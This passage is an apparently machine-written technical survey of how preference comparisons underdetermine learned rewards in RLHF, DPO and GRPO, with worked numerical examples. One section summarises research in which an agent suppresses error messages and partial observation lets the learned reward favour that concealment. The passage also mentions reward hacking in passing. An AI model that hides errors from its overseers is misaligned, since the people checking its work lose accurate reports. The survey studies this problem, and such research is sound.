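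The separate zeros therefore add the same amount to every policy's expected reward, so they don't change how policies rank, with or without a KL penalty. A common scale also leaves the ranking by expected reward unchanged, but it affects how strongly a given KL penalty restrains training.

A separate scale for each prompt does change the ranking. Suppose that one update to a model would replace a wrong dose with a right one, while another would improve a film recommendation, and that the developer can make only one of them. Labelers find the medical difference hard to judge and the difference between the films easy:

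| | True gap | β | Learned gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine question | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 73% |
| Film recommendation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

When both prompts are equally common, the medical update is worth four times as much as the other, but under the learned reward it is worth only half as much. The comparisons for each prompt fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so collecting more of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The same thing can happen when labelers have equal preferences but careful labelers are assigned to one topic and hurried ones to another.

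Whitfill and Slocum use a similar trade-off to prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from records of which response is better. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, and a second makes two improvements to spelling and style, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but the first is better overall. Someone who valued the medical correction at only 0.1 would answer every comparison the same way, but the second model would be better for them. An algorithm that receives only those answers must choose the same model for both people, so it chooses the worse model for one of them. Win rates can solve this problem, but only if sensitivity is the same on every prompt or the developer knows how it varies.

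Such trade-offs seem to arise in training. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27 comparisons rose.

### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Sensitivity can even vary between pairs of responses to one prompt. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are nearly equal from those that are hard because an important difference is difficult to notice. Both produce win rates near 50%. Attention only rescales the utilities if it is the same for every pair, but Xing proves that if it varies freely, any utility that ranks the responses correctly can fit the choice probabilities exactly. The fit requires each pair's sensitivity to equal its log-odds divided by its utility gap.

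The invented counts for the medicine question show how little comparisons determine about the utilities. The table treats the counts as exact win rates and lists the sensitivities that would produce them from the original utilities (0, 0.75 and 1) and from their cubes (0, 0.42 and 1).

| Pair | Log-odds | β needed with u | β needed with u³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral over wrong dose | 2.20 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
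| Right dose over referral | 0.85 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Right dose over wrong dose | 2.59 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Both utilities fit perfectly, but they disagree about whether to take the gamble between a right and a wrong dose. So if sensitivity can vary without restriction, the win rates provide no cardinal information. If people also tend to choose one response by default, for reasons such as its format or position, and this tendency can vary freely by pair, any utility can fit, including one that ranks the responses in the wrong order.

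An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit ignores this variation and can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but people are far more attentive when comparing B with C. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. If the three pairs are compared equally often, the fitted utilities are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks above A because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

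Complete freedom is an extreme assumption, and developers will often have some idea of which comparisons are easy. But they have to get this information from a source other than the choices, such as response times or experts who check a sample of the pairs.

### Rewards that add up over many steps

An agent that edits files or controls a robot acts in many steps. At each step it starts in a state s, takes an action a, arrives in a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The whole sequence is called a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ. In the standard model, a person who compares two trajectories responds to the difference between their returns, so the comparisons provide only indirect evidence about the rewards of individual steps.

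Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to R unlimited data would fail to detect. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a coding agent plans, writes and submits a program, earning 0, 0 and 10 for the three steps, with no discounting. Setting Φ to 0 at the start, 3 after planning, 7 after writing and 0 at the end changes the rewards to 3, 4 and 3. The total is still 10, because each value of Φ added at one step is subtracted at the next. So we can't tell from comparisons of complete trajectories whether the reward belongs to the finished program or to the stages along the way. If Φ is 2 at the start instead, every return falls by 2, which also leaves the comparisons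 unchanged.

Their theorems cover several kinds of data, with the discount factor known throughout:

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all trajectory fragments, β known | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, β known | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; rewards for steps that the agent can never reach |
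| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same, plus a positive scale |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the same, and possibly more |

Comparisons of fragments reveal so much because they include comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. Such a comparison shows whether the step is better than nothing, which fixes the zero. If β is unknown, noisy comparisons of complete trajectories leave only the zero and the scale undetermined, just as choices between lotteries do. Ideal Bradley-Terry data are then as informative as von Neumann and Morgenstern's indifference questions, but only if people make mistakes in precisely the way the model assumes.

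The best policy in a fixed environment stays the same under all the changes in the table's first three rows. It also stays the same under a much larger class of changes to the reward, those that keep the same actions best in every state. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, since they may preserve only an order. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a short argument that comparisons can determine the best policy. The logistic curve is invertible, so exact choice probabilities determine every difference between returns when β is known. Returns are therefore identified up to an additive constant, which can't change which policy is best.

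Rewards inferred from people's own actions have a similar ambiguity. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study decision-makers who choose better actions more often. Shifting the reward in each state s by c(s), with a correction for the expected shift in the next state, would not change the observed behaviour. In a one-step task, this shift is b(x). The paper also sets the temperature to 1, because its effect cannot be separated from that of the reward's scale. Differences between the long-run values of policies can still be identified in those units, even though the reward itself cannot.

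These guarantees weaken when the environment changes. For example, if a coding agent trains without network access, no comparison constrains the reward for what it does with a network connection. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for rewards inferred from behaviour. If the probabilities with which actions lead to the next states change, the learned reward can be left almost unconstrained. That theorem does not apply to comparisons of complete trajectories, because they contain information about separate outcomes of the same action.

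### When a constant changes the best policy

Adding a constant to each step's reward can change which policy is best, although adding one to each return does not. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers a task in which an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. The best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns each −1 into +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal and collect points for as long as possible.

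Comparisons of equal-length clips can't distinguish these two rewards. If each clip lasts two steps, the change adds 4 to both returns and cancels out. Comparisons between complete trajectories of different lengths would reveal the difference, because a ten-step route would gain 20 and a three-step route only 6. But researchers have commonly shown people short clips of the same length. Knox and colleagues report that the standard method did extremely badly in grid worlds with variable-length episodes unless they added a correction. Many researchers avoid the problem by making every episode the same length.

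This problem does not arise when a language model writes one response and the episode ends, because all episodes then have the same length. It would arise if a reward model scored every turn of a conversation and the policy could influence when the conversation ended. Adding a large enough constant to every score would then favour prolonging the conversation, and subtracting one would favour cutting it short.

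Knox and colleagues give two further cases in which comparisons fail to determine the best policy. In one, people never make mistakes, so their comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes. As with the medicine question, the order does not settle whether a gamble is worth taking. The problem can arise even without chance. Suppose an agent can finish in one step with a penalty of 10 or in two steps with a smaller penalty for each. The longer route is better if each of its steps has a penalty of 4 and worse if each has a penalty of 6, but in both cases every comparison of single steps favours the one with the smaller penalty.

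In the other case, people compare only single steps, so their choices contain no information about the discount factor γ. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and 1.5 one step later should wait if γ is 0.9, which makes the later reward worth 1.35, but not if γ is 0.5, which makes it worth 0.75.

Knox and colleagues prove that these problems disappear if people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Unlimited comparisons of that kind determine which policies are best. The result relies on a different assumption about human choice, that people recognise good decisions when they see them.

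### When the judge sees only part of what happened

The result that returns are identified up to a constant also requires the person to see everything relevant. Lang and colleagues study cases where the person doesn't, generously assuming that the developer knows exactly what the person believes after each observation. The person's choices then reveal only the average return they expect given what they saw, so the developer can't distinguish between two sets of returns with the same averages.

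In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed them. Suppose someone who sees this log thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. They would make the same choices if both installations had a return of 5 as they would if the return were −15 without suppression and 25 with it, since both pairs average 5. The second pair heavily rewards concealment, and no further comparison of logs can rule it out.

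Partial observation does not always have this effect. Rewards for individual states must add up consistently across many trajectories, and in another of Lang and colleagues' examples this requirement removes all the ambiguity. They also tested four small cases with a simulated human. A learner that ignored the human's limited view never found the best policy, while one that took it into account found it in three cases. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity remained.

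### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Standard training picks one of the rewards that fit the data, depending on details such as regularisation, and optimises it as if it were the true one. A developer can instead use other knowledge to choose deliberately. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a hand-written reward and uses comparisons to correct it. When the written reward ranks two trajectories wrongly, the comparison does not determine whether to raise the reward of the better one or lower the reward of the worse one. The method favours lowering, on the grounds that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by scoring bad behaviour too highly. It also discourages corrections where the written reward already matches the person's preference. Both tendencies weaken over time so that more data can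 override them. In tests with simulated preferences, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward that fits the data. Their rule finds each decision's worst-case loss across these rewards, then selects the decision with the smallest one. It requires no probabilities over rewards and gives the developer a bound on the error.

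In their experiment, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm must estimate how much more Alice values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, the rewards that still fit the feedback imply differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the same set could give an error of up to 1.64. The range includes zero, which shows that six pieces of feedback were too few even to establish which policy Alice preferred.

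Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles only this task of estimating the difference between two policies. They prove that the data and computation it needs grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The general rule is harder to apply to a language model, and it requires limits on the size of the rewards, which they keep between 0 and 1 at each step. Without such limits, multiplying a reward that fits the data by a large enough number would make the worst-case loss arbitrarily large.

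The choice between the medical update and the film update can depend on those limits. The learned gaps are 1 for medicine and 2 for films. If the developer knows only that β lies between 0.25 and 2 on each prompt, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4 for medicine and from 1 to 8 for films. Choosing the medical update risks a loss of up to 7.5 relative to the alternative, while choosing the film update risks at most 3. A developer who follows the robust rule therefore chooses the film update, although the medical one is better. If the developer also learns that β is at most 0.5 for the medicine question and at least 1 for films, the medical gap must be at least 2 and the film gap at most 2. The medical update is then at least as good under every reward that fits the comparisons and these limits.

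## How a wrong model of choice bends the learned utility

The Bradley-Terry model may also assume the wrong curve relating utility differences to choice probabilities. Then, even if all the comparisons come from one judge with stable preferences, the learned utilities can be in the right order but have gaps of the wrong relative sizes, and more judgments will not correct them. This error can change which gambles look worthwhile, because the learned utility is not an affine transformation of the judge's true utility. Pooling several people's choices can also bend the utility.

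### What each assumption determines

The table is based on the medicine question, where the true utilities are 0 for the wrong dose (A), 0.75 for the referral (B) and 1 for the right dose (C). It covers the case of unlimited comparisons from one judge. The utilities of A and C are fixed at 0 and 1, so only B's has to be estimated.

| Assumption about choice | Values for B that fit |
|---|---|
| The judge always picks the better answer | Anything between 0 and 1 |
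| Win rates rise with the utility gap along an unknown curve, and only A, B and C exist | Anything between 0.5 and 1 |
| The same, with a rich set of further answers | 0.75 |
| The curve is known and correct | 0.75 |
| The curve is assumed and wrong | One value, usually not 0.75 |

In the first row, any increasing transformation of the utilities fits the comparisons equally well, so B could be better or worse than an even chance of A or C.

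The judge's errors show which gap in utility is larger. If win rates depend only on the gap, the pair that the judge orders more consistently has the larger gap. The judge picks B over A more reliably than C over B, so B is closer to C than to A. This rules out the cubed utility, which put B at 0.42, closer to A. It also shows that B is better than an even chance of A or C, but not whether B is better than a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A.

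Further answers narrow the range even if nobody knows the curve. If a fourth answer beats A exactly as often as C beats it, its utility must be 0.5, halfway between those of A and C. A fifth answer, found in the same way between the fourth and C, has a utility of 0.75. If the judge splits evenly between the fifth answer and B, B's utility is also 0.75. Suppes and Winet, in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, worked out when an ordering of differences measures utility up to a linear transformation. Gerard Debreu examined the link between choice probabilities and cardinal utility in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*.

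Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a version for learned policies. Suppose that two utility functions both reproduce every win rate under some increasing curve. They order the gaps in the same way, so an increasing function m converts the gaps of one into the gaps of the other. For three responses to a prompt, the gap between the first and the third is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so

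m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t)

The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation for gaps of every size are straight lines through zero. The two utilities therefore differ only by a scale factor shared by all prompts and a constant added for each prompt, and neither changes how policies rank.

The proof requires gaps that vary continuously and triples of responses in which people have compared all three pairs. A language model can write enough responses to provide the variety in gaps. But when people judge each pair only once, the win rates have to be estimated from groups of similar pairs.

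### Fitting the wrong curve

Suppose three responses A, B and C have true utilities of 0, 1 and 3. The judge follows Thurstone's model, with errors scaled so that a utility gap of d gives a win rate of Φ(d). The judge compares only A with B and B with C. B beats A with probability Φ(1) = 0.841, and C beats B with probability Φ(2) = 0.977.

A developer who assumes Bradley-Terry converts these rates into log-odds:

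log(0.841/0.159) = 1.67 and log(0.977/0.023) = 3.76

The fitted utilities of A, B and C are 0, 1.67 and 5.43, so the second gap is 2.25 times the first instead of twice as large. This is enough to reverse a preference between gambles. A gamble with a 32% chance of C and otherwise A has a true expected utility of 0.96, which is less than B's utility of 1, but its expected utility under the fitted values is 1.74, which is more than B's 1.67. The fitted model reproduces both win rates exactly, so the developer can't detect the error from these data.

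In principle, adding the third pair, A and C, would expose the mistake. The fitted utilities imply that C loses to A 4.4 times in a thousand, whereas the judge's true rate is 1.3 times in a thousand. Detecting this difference takes thousands of judgments of that pair. If the developer fits Bradley-Terry anyway, the result depends on which pairs people compared, because the fit is closest to the true probabilities on those pairs. The last column of the table gives the chance of C at which the gamble is as good as B.

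| Data and method | A | B | C | Break-even chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 0 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| A–B and B–C | 0 | 1.67 | 5.43 | 31% |
| A–B and A–C | 0 | 1.67 | 6.61 | 25% |
| A–C and B–C | 0 | 2.85 | 6.61 | 43% |
| All pairs equally, maximum likelihood | 0 | 1.69 | 5.56 | 30% |
| All pairs equally, least squares on the log-odds | 0 | 2.06 | 6.21 | 33% |

The judge is the same in every row. Comparing both better responses with A makes gambles look too attractive, while comparing both worse responses with C makes gambles look too unattractive. The last row uses the rule in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which fits utility gaps to the observed log-odds by least squares. The result is nearly right here, mostly by luck. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) points out that a wrong Bradley-Terry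 model still has a best fit, unique up to a constant, as long as the win rates stay away from zero, so a stable, unique answer is not evidence that the model is right.

Fitting a logistic curve to choices that follow Thurstone's curve does little harm if the compared responses are close in utility. For true gaps of up to 1, the log-odds are between 1.60 and 1.67 times the gap, so the relationship is almost linear. The ratio rises to 2.2 for a gap of 3 and 2.6 for a gap of 4. A developer can therefore limit the distortion by measuring large gaps as sums of small ones, which is some reason to prefer comparisons that are near-ties.

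Other curves distort the learned utility more. Suppose a judge gives a bonus of 1.5 to whichever response appears first, and the interface randomizes the order. The average win rate is then an even mixture of two curves, one shifted left and the other right. Kallus uses a mixture of this form in experiments, with steep logistic curves. A utility gap of 1 produces a win rate of only 56%, but a gap of 2 produces 94%. Bradley-Terry converts these win rates to gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so a ratio of two to one becomes more than eleven to one. A developer who had recorded the order could correct for this particular bias.

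The procedure that builds the dataset can also determine the curve, even when the judge makes no errors. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry formula holds whenever preferred and rejected responses come from two independent draws. The utility it recovers is

r(x, y) = log(p⁺(y|x)/p⁻(y|x))

where p⁺ is the probability of drawing y as the preferred response and p⁻ the probability of drawing it as the rejected one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies a common way of building such datasets, in which the preferred response is the best of N samples from a model. If the rejected response is a separate random sample from the same model, the theorem gives a utility of (N − 1) · log q(y) plus a constant, where q(y) is the share of the model's responses that are worse than y.

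With N = 4, a response at the model's 10th percentile is 4.8 below the median response, and the median is 2.1 below the best. These gaps depend only on N and on how the responses rank among the model's own samples. They would be the same whether the best response were only slightly better than the median or the only useful one.

### Estimating the curve

If the curve is unknown, one remedy is to estimate it along with the utility. Kallus proposes three ways to do this for a policy trained directly on comparisons, where the policy's probabilities serve as the implicit utility, as in DPO.

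The first method alternates between two steps. It holds the policy's utility gaps fixed and finds the increasing curve that best predicts the judge's choices from them, then holds the curve fixed and improves the policy. The second method estimates the curve by averaging the choices on pairs with similar gaps. It is built so that small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy.

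The third avoids the curve by comparing pairs with other pairs. If win rates rise with the gap, judges should contradict the learned utility mostly on pairs where its gap is small. The method therefore penalises a utility when judges contradict it on a pair with a large gap and agree with it on a pair with a small one. In Kallus's version for DPO, s_i is the implicit gap between the preferred and rejected responses in comparison i, and the loss for two comparisons is

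log(1 + e^(−(s_i + s_j)))

Ordinary DPO applies the same function to one comparison at a time, so it only tests each gap against zero. Comparing gaps with one another uses the information that the ladder's middle rows depend on. Kallus proves that, given a rich enough set of comparisons, only the true utility, up to scale, optimises the ideal version of this ranking method, which counts misordered pairs instead of using the logistic loss.

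None of these methods can recover the scale, because rescaling the utility and the curve together leaves every win rate unchanged. The effect of a given KL weight λ therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Kallus instead has the developer set a limit on the total KL divergence from the reference policy, and adjusts the strength of training until the policy reaches that limit. Two utilities that differ only in scale then lead to the same policy.

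In a synthetic test with ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons, repeated 1,000 times, all the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. As the shift in the mixture grew from 0 to 1.5, DPO's reward fell. The smoothing method did best throughout, and the alternating method did worse than that but stayed roughly steady. The ranking method withstood small shifts but not large ones, probably because its practical version still contains a logistic loss.

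Kallus then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on choices between two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. DPO again got worse as the curve moved away from the logistic, and the ranking method was the most stable alternative. The experiment had only four repetitions, and another reward model simulated the judge. The experiment shows that the methods can run on a language model, but it doesn't measure how far real labelers depart from the logistic curve.

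*Sign-SZPO* (2025) presents an algorithm that uses comparisons to estimate only the sign of a difference in value, not its size. The algorithm uses this sign to choose the direction in which to change the policy. It needs no link function, but it produces only a policy, so the developer has no learned utility to inspect or reuse.

### When the curve differs from pair to pair

Estimating a curve works only if the same curve applies to every pair. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) calls a utility "psychometric" if the difference in utility between two options represents both how strongly someone prefers one to the other and how easy the two are to compare. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that utility is psychometric in this sense.

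An obvious typo shows how they come apart. Suppose that a judge sees a clean answer, the same answer with a typo, and one with a plainly dangerous error. Nobody has trouble with any of these comparisons. If the judge clicks at random 4% of the time and otherwise picks the better answer, the better answer wins 98% of the time in all three pairs. Fitting Bradley-Terry to equal numbers of each comparison gives:

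| | Dangerous error | Typo | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Fitted utility | 0 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

The typo is really 1% as bad as the dangerous error, but the fitted utility makes it half as bad. Training a policy on this utility would reward always making a typo as much, on average, as giving a clean answer half the time and a dangerous one the other half. If people had compared only the clean answer with each of the others, the fitted gap between the clean answer and either faulty one would have been 3.9.

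In their 2017 work on video clips, Christiano and colleagues modelled random clicks by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted win rate never exceeded 95%, however large the gap in reward. This prevents careless answers from making a large gap look small. But it doesn't show how much worse a dangerous error is than a typo, because win rates at the ceiling contain no further information about the size of the gap.

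Difficulty also varies systematically between pairs that are far from the ceiling. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, model the ease of a comparison as increasing in

|v_x − v_y| / d(x, y)

where v is an option's value and d measures how dissimilar the options are. A comparison is easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect, because the judge then has no trade-off to make.

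One of their examples compares phone plans. Plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte, plan X costs $11 plus $3.45, and plan Z costs $32 plus $1.60. Someone who uses 11.4 gigabytes a month pays about $62 under Y and about $50 under X or Z. It is much easier to see that X is better than Y than to see that Z is. Bradley-Terry would therefore infer a larger utility gap between X and Y than between Z and Y, although X and Z are worth the same to this customer.

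In their experiments on consumer goods, lotteries and delayed payments, people facing the same problem twice were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently when the trade-off was hardest than when it was easiest. Differences between people and closeness in value did not fully explain this. Their model explained 70% of the predictable variation in choices between goods and over 90% for lotteries and delayed payments. None of these experiments involved judging text. But choosing between a more accurate response and a more readable one involves the same kind of trade-off, so a reward model may well learn too small a utility gap between them.

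Three pairs can be enough to detect such variation. If one increasing curve applied to every pair, and A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A would beat C more often than A beat B or B beat C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example that breaks this rule, in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. No mixture of people who each follow a single curve could produce this pattern, but one person who finds A and C hard to compare could. Milder violations could come from differences in taste or from difficulty. In existing data on snacks and image similarity, Si found that differences in taste explained them better.

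Detecting the problem does not solve it. Xing proved that if attention can vary freely, any utility with the right order can fit the comparisons. Econometrics has a similar result for models that let the error distribution vary by pair and require only that the better option win more than half the time. Kallus explains that under these assumptions, comparisons can determine a utility up to scale only if the analyst severely restricts its form, for example to a weighted sum of known features, which is far less flexible than a neural network.

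The learned utilities can even rank options in the wrong order if the errors are skewed. *Time will tell* (2018) considers an option that usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. Suppose it is better than its rival by 1 70% of the time and worse by 5 the other 30%. It wins 70% of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.8 lower. Common link functions rule this out by assuming that errors in the two directions are equally likely.

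### What people judge when they compare behaviour

The model of choice can also be wrong about which quantity people respond to. When an agent acts over many steps, researchers usually assume that people compare the total rewards of two clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second. A judge who responds to regret, the amount by which the driver's actions fall short of the best available ones, would also prefer the second clip.

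To test which model fits better, they recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because everyone had learned the same rewards, the researchers could calculate both the summed reward and the regret of each clip.

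They measured each model by its average negative log-likelihood on choices it had not been fitted to, where lower is better. Regret scored 0.57, summed reward 0.62 and guessing 0.69. These scores mean that the typical probability given to the choices people actually made was roughly 57% for regret, 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward, but both models left much of what people did unexplained.

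The difference still affected what an agent learned. With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, reward functions fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those fitted under the summed-reward model. With several hundred preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour. If anything, the comparison favoured the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of clips specifically to help it, and without those clips it did worse than moving at random.

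If people judge by regret and the developer assumes summed reward, the fitted reward absorbs their foresight. Write V(s) for the best total reward still available from state s. In a task without chance, the negative of a step's regret is

r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) − V(s)

A developer who fits summed rewards to these choices will learn this quantity instead of r. This is an example of potential shaping, so the best policy stays the same. The mistake matters more in a task with chance. For example, buying a losing lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a winning one, so the comparisons contain no information about how much better it is to win.

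### Changing the judge to fit the model

A developer can also try to get people to choose the way the algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this in randomised experiments with the delivery game. The first displayed each clip's summed reward or regret while people chose. The second trained people to calculate one of these quantities, with practice and feedback. The third changed only the question. Controls were asked "Which path do you prefer?", while others were asked which path had better immediate outcomes (for summed reward) or reflected better decision-making (for regret).

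The table shows how often people's choices matched those of someone who followed the target rule without error.

| Intervention | Target rule | People (treated / control) | Match in control group | Match in treated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train, then test in the same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
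| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train, then test in a different game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every control group, people's choices were closer to regret than to summed reward, which agrees with the earlier study and left less room to move them further toward regret. The display had large effects, but it requires the developer to know the true reward. Training is more practical, but for regret it did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because people found the calculation tiring. They rated their ability to work out regret at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for summed reward.

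Changing the question helped only for summed reward. In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. They tried the question about decision-making again and a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", meant to promote a third rule. Neither question shifted people significantly towards its target, but the new one shifted them towards regret.

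A closer match between people's choices and the assumed model did not always produce a better reward function. Training people to use summed reward in the original game raised the match by 22 points, but the rewards learned from their choices led to near-optimal behaviour less often than those learned from the control group. The researchers attribute this to the fact that choices based on summed reward do not fully determine the reward function. People also rated their agreement with the summed-reward rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret.

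The training and question experiments had nine or ten people in each group. Their significance tests counted hundreds of judgments separately, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. The researchers had also taught participants the rewards, so the experiments did not test whether training would change how people express their own preferences. When a chatbot writes a single response, the difference in regret between two responses equals the difference in reward, so the choice between these two rules matters only for agents that act over several steps.

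## What the ambiguities do when a policy is optimised

Comparisons do not determine the zero point or scale of the reward, and both can differ from prompt to prompt. A wrong model of how people choose can also distort the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Some of these errors have no effect on the trained policy, but others change which prompts it improves on most or how much risk it takes. The effect also depends on the training method, because some methods discard part of the reward before using it.

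### From reward to policy

The standard objective is the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a short proof of its solution. For a single prompt, dividing the objective by λ and combining its two terms gives

Σ_y π(y) · log(π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / π(y))

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) over all responses, and define

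π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

The expression above then equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Log Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. The proof assumes that training can set the probability of every response separately, which a real network can only approximate.

The separate zeros still don't change the policy here, because adding a constant b(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues also prove this.

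Multiplying every reward by the same number a has the same effect as dividing λ by a. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often and λ is 1. The optimised policy produces the better response 73% of the time if the reward gap is 1, and 88% of the time if the gap is 2. These are also the Bradley-Terry win rates for those gaps, so the policy produces the better response exactly as often as labelers pick it. If λ is 0.25, the policy produces the better response 98% of the time for a gap of 1. Developers who try several values of λ and keep the one that works best have largely corrected for the common scale of the rewards.

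Tuning λ cannot correct a scale that differs between prompts. In the earlier example, correcting a wrong dose was worth 4 and improving a film recommendation was worth 1, but labelers found the medical difference harder to judge, so the learned gaps were 1 for the dose and 2 for the film. The table shows the best policies for the true and learned gaps, starting from an even split on each prompt. The last row uses λ = 1.7 instead of 1 so that its total KL divergence matches that of the row above.

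| | Right dose | Better film | Gain in true utility, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Trained on the learned gaps | 73% | 88% | 1.3 |
| Trained on the true gaps | 91% | 64% | 1.8 |

Training on the learned gaps moves the policy equally far from the reference, but most of that movement goes to films.

A nonaffine change can also reverse the direction of training. In the earlier example, the policy either refers the user to a pharmacist or attempts a dose that is right half the time. Cubing the utilities lowers the value of a referral from 0.75 to 0.42 but leaves the value of an attempt at 0.5. Suppose that the reference policy refers the user half the time, λ is 0.25, and training can change how often the policy attempts a dose but not how often an attempt succeeds. The best policy then refers the user 73% of the time under the true utilities but only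 42% of the time under their cubes.

### What each training method ignores

The simplest way to use a reward model is to sample n responses, score them and keep the best. Only the order of the scores matters, so any increasing transformation of them gives the same result, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for this method. But if the score is the sum of two rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, their relative scales and shapes affect which response comes first.

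Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response an "advantage":

advantage of response i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO therefore removes the zero point and scale of each prompt's rewards.

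In groups of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1, so only the order of the rewards matters. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter too. If a group contains one wrong dose, one referral and one right dose, the true utilities give advantages of −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98, so the referral becomes more likely. Cubing the utilities keeps their order but changes the advantages to −1.16, −0.13 and 1.28, so the referral becomes less likely.

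GRPO normalises rewards within each prompt, which removes their scale but does not recover the true one. It would therefore treat the medicine and film prompts alike. With the same total KL divergence as in the table, the policy would produce the better response 82% of the time on both prompts, for a gain of 1.6. That is better than training on the learned gaps, but only because those gaps were in the wrong order. If they had been right, normalising would have discarded useful information. Normalising also turns a reward difference of 0.01 between two responses into the same training signal as a difference of 10.

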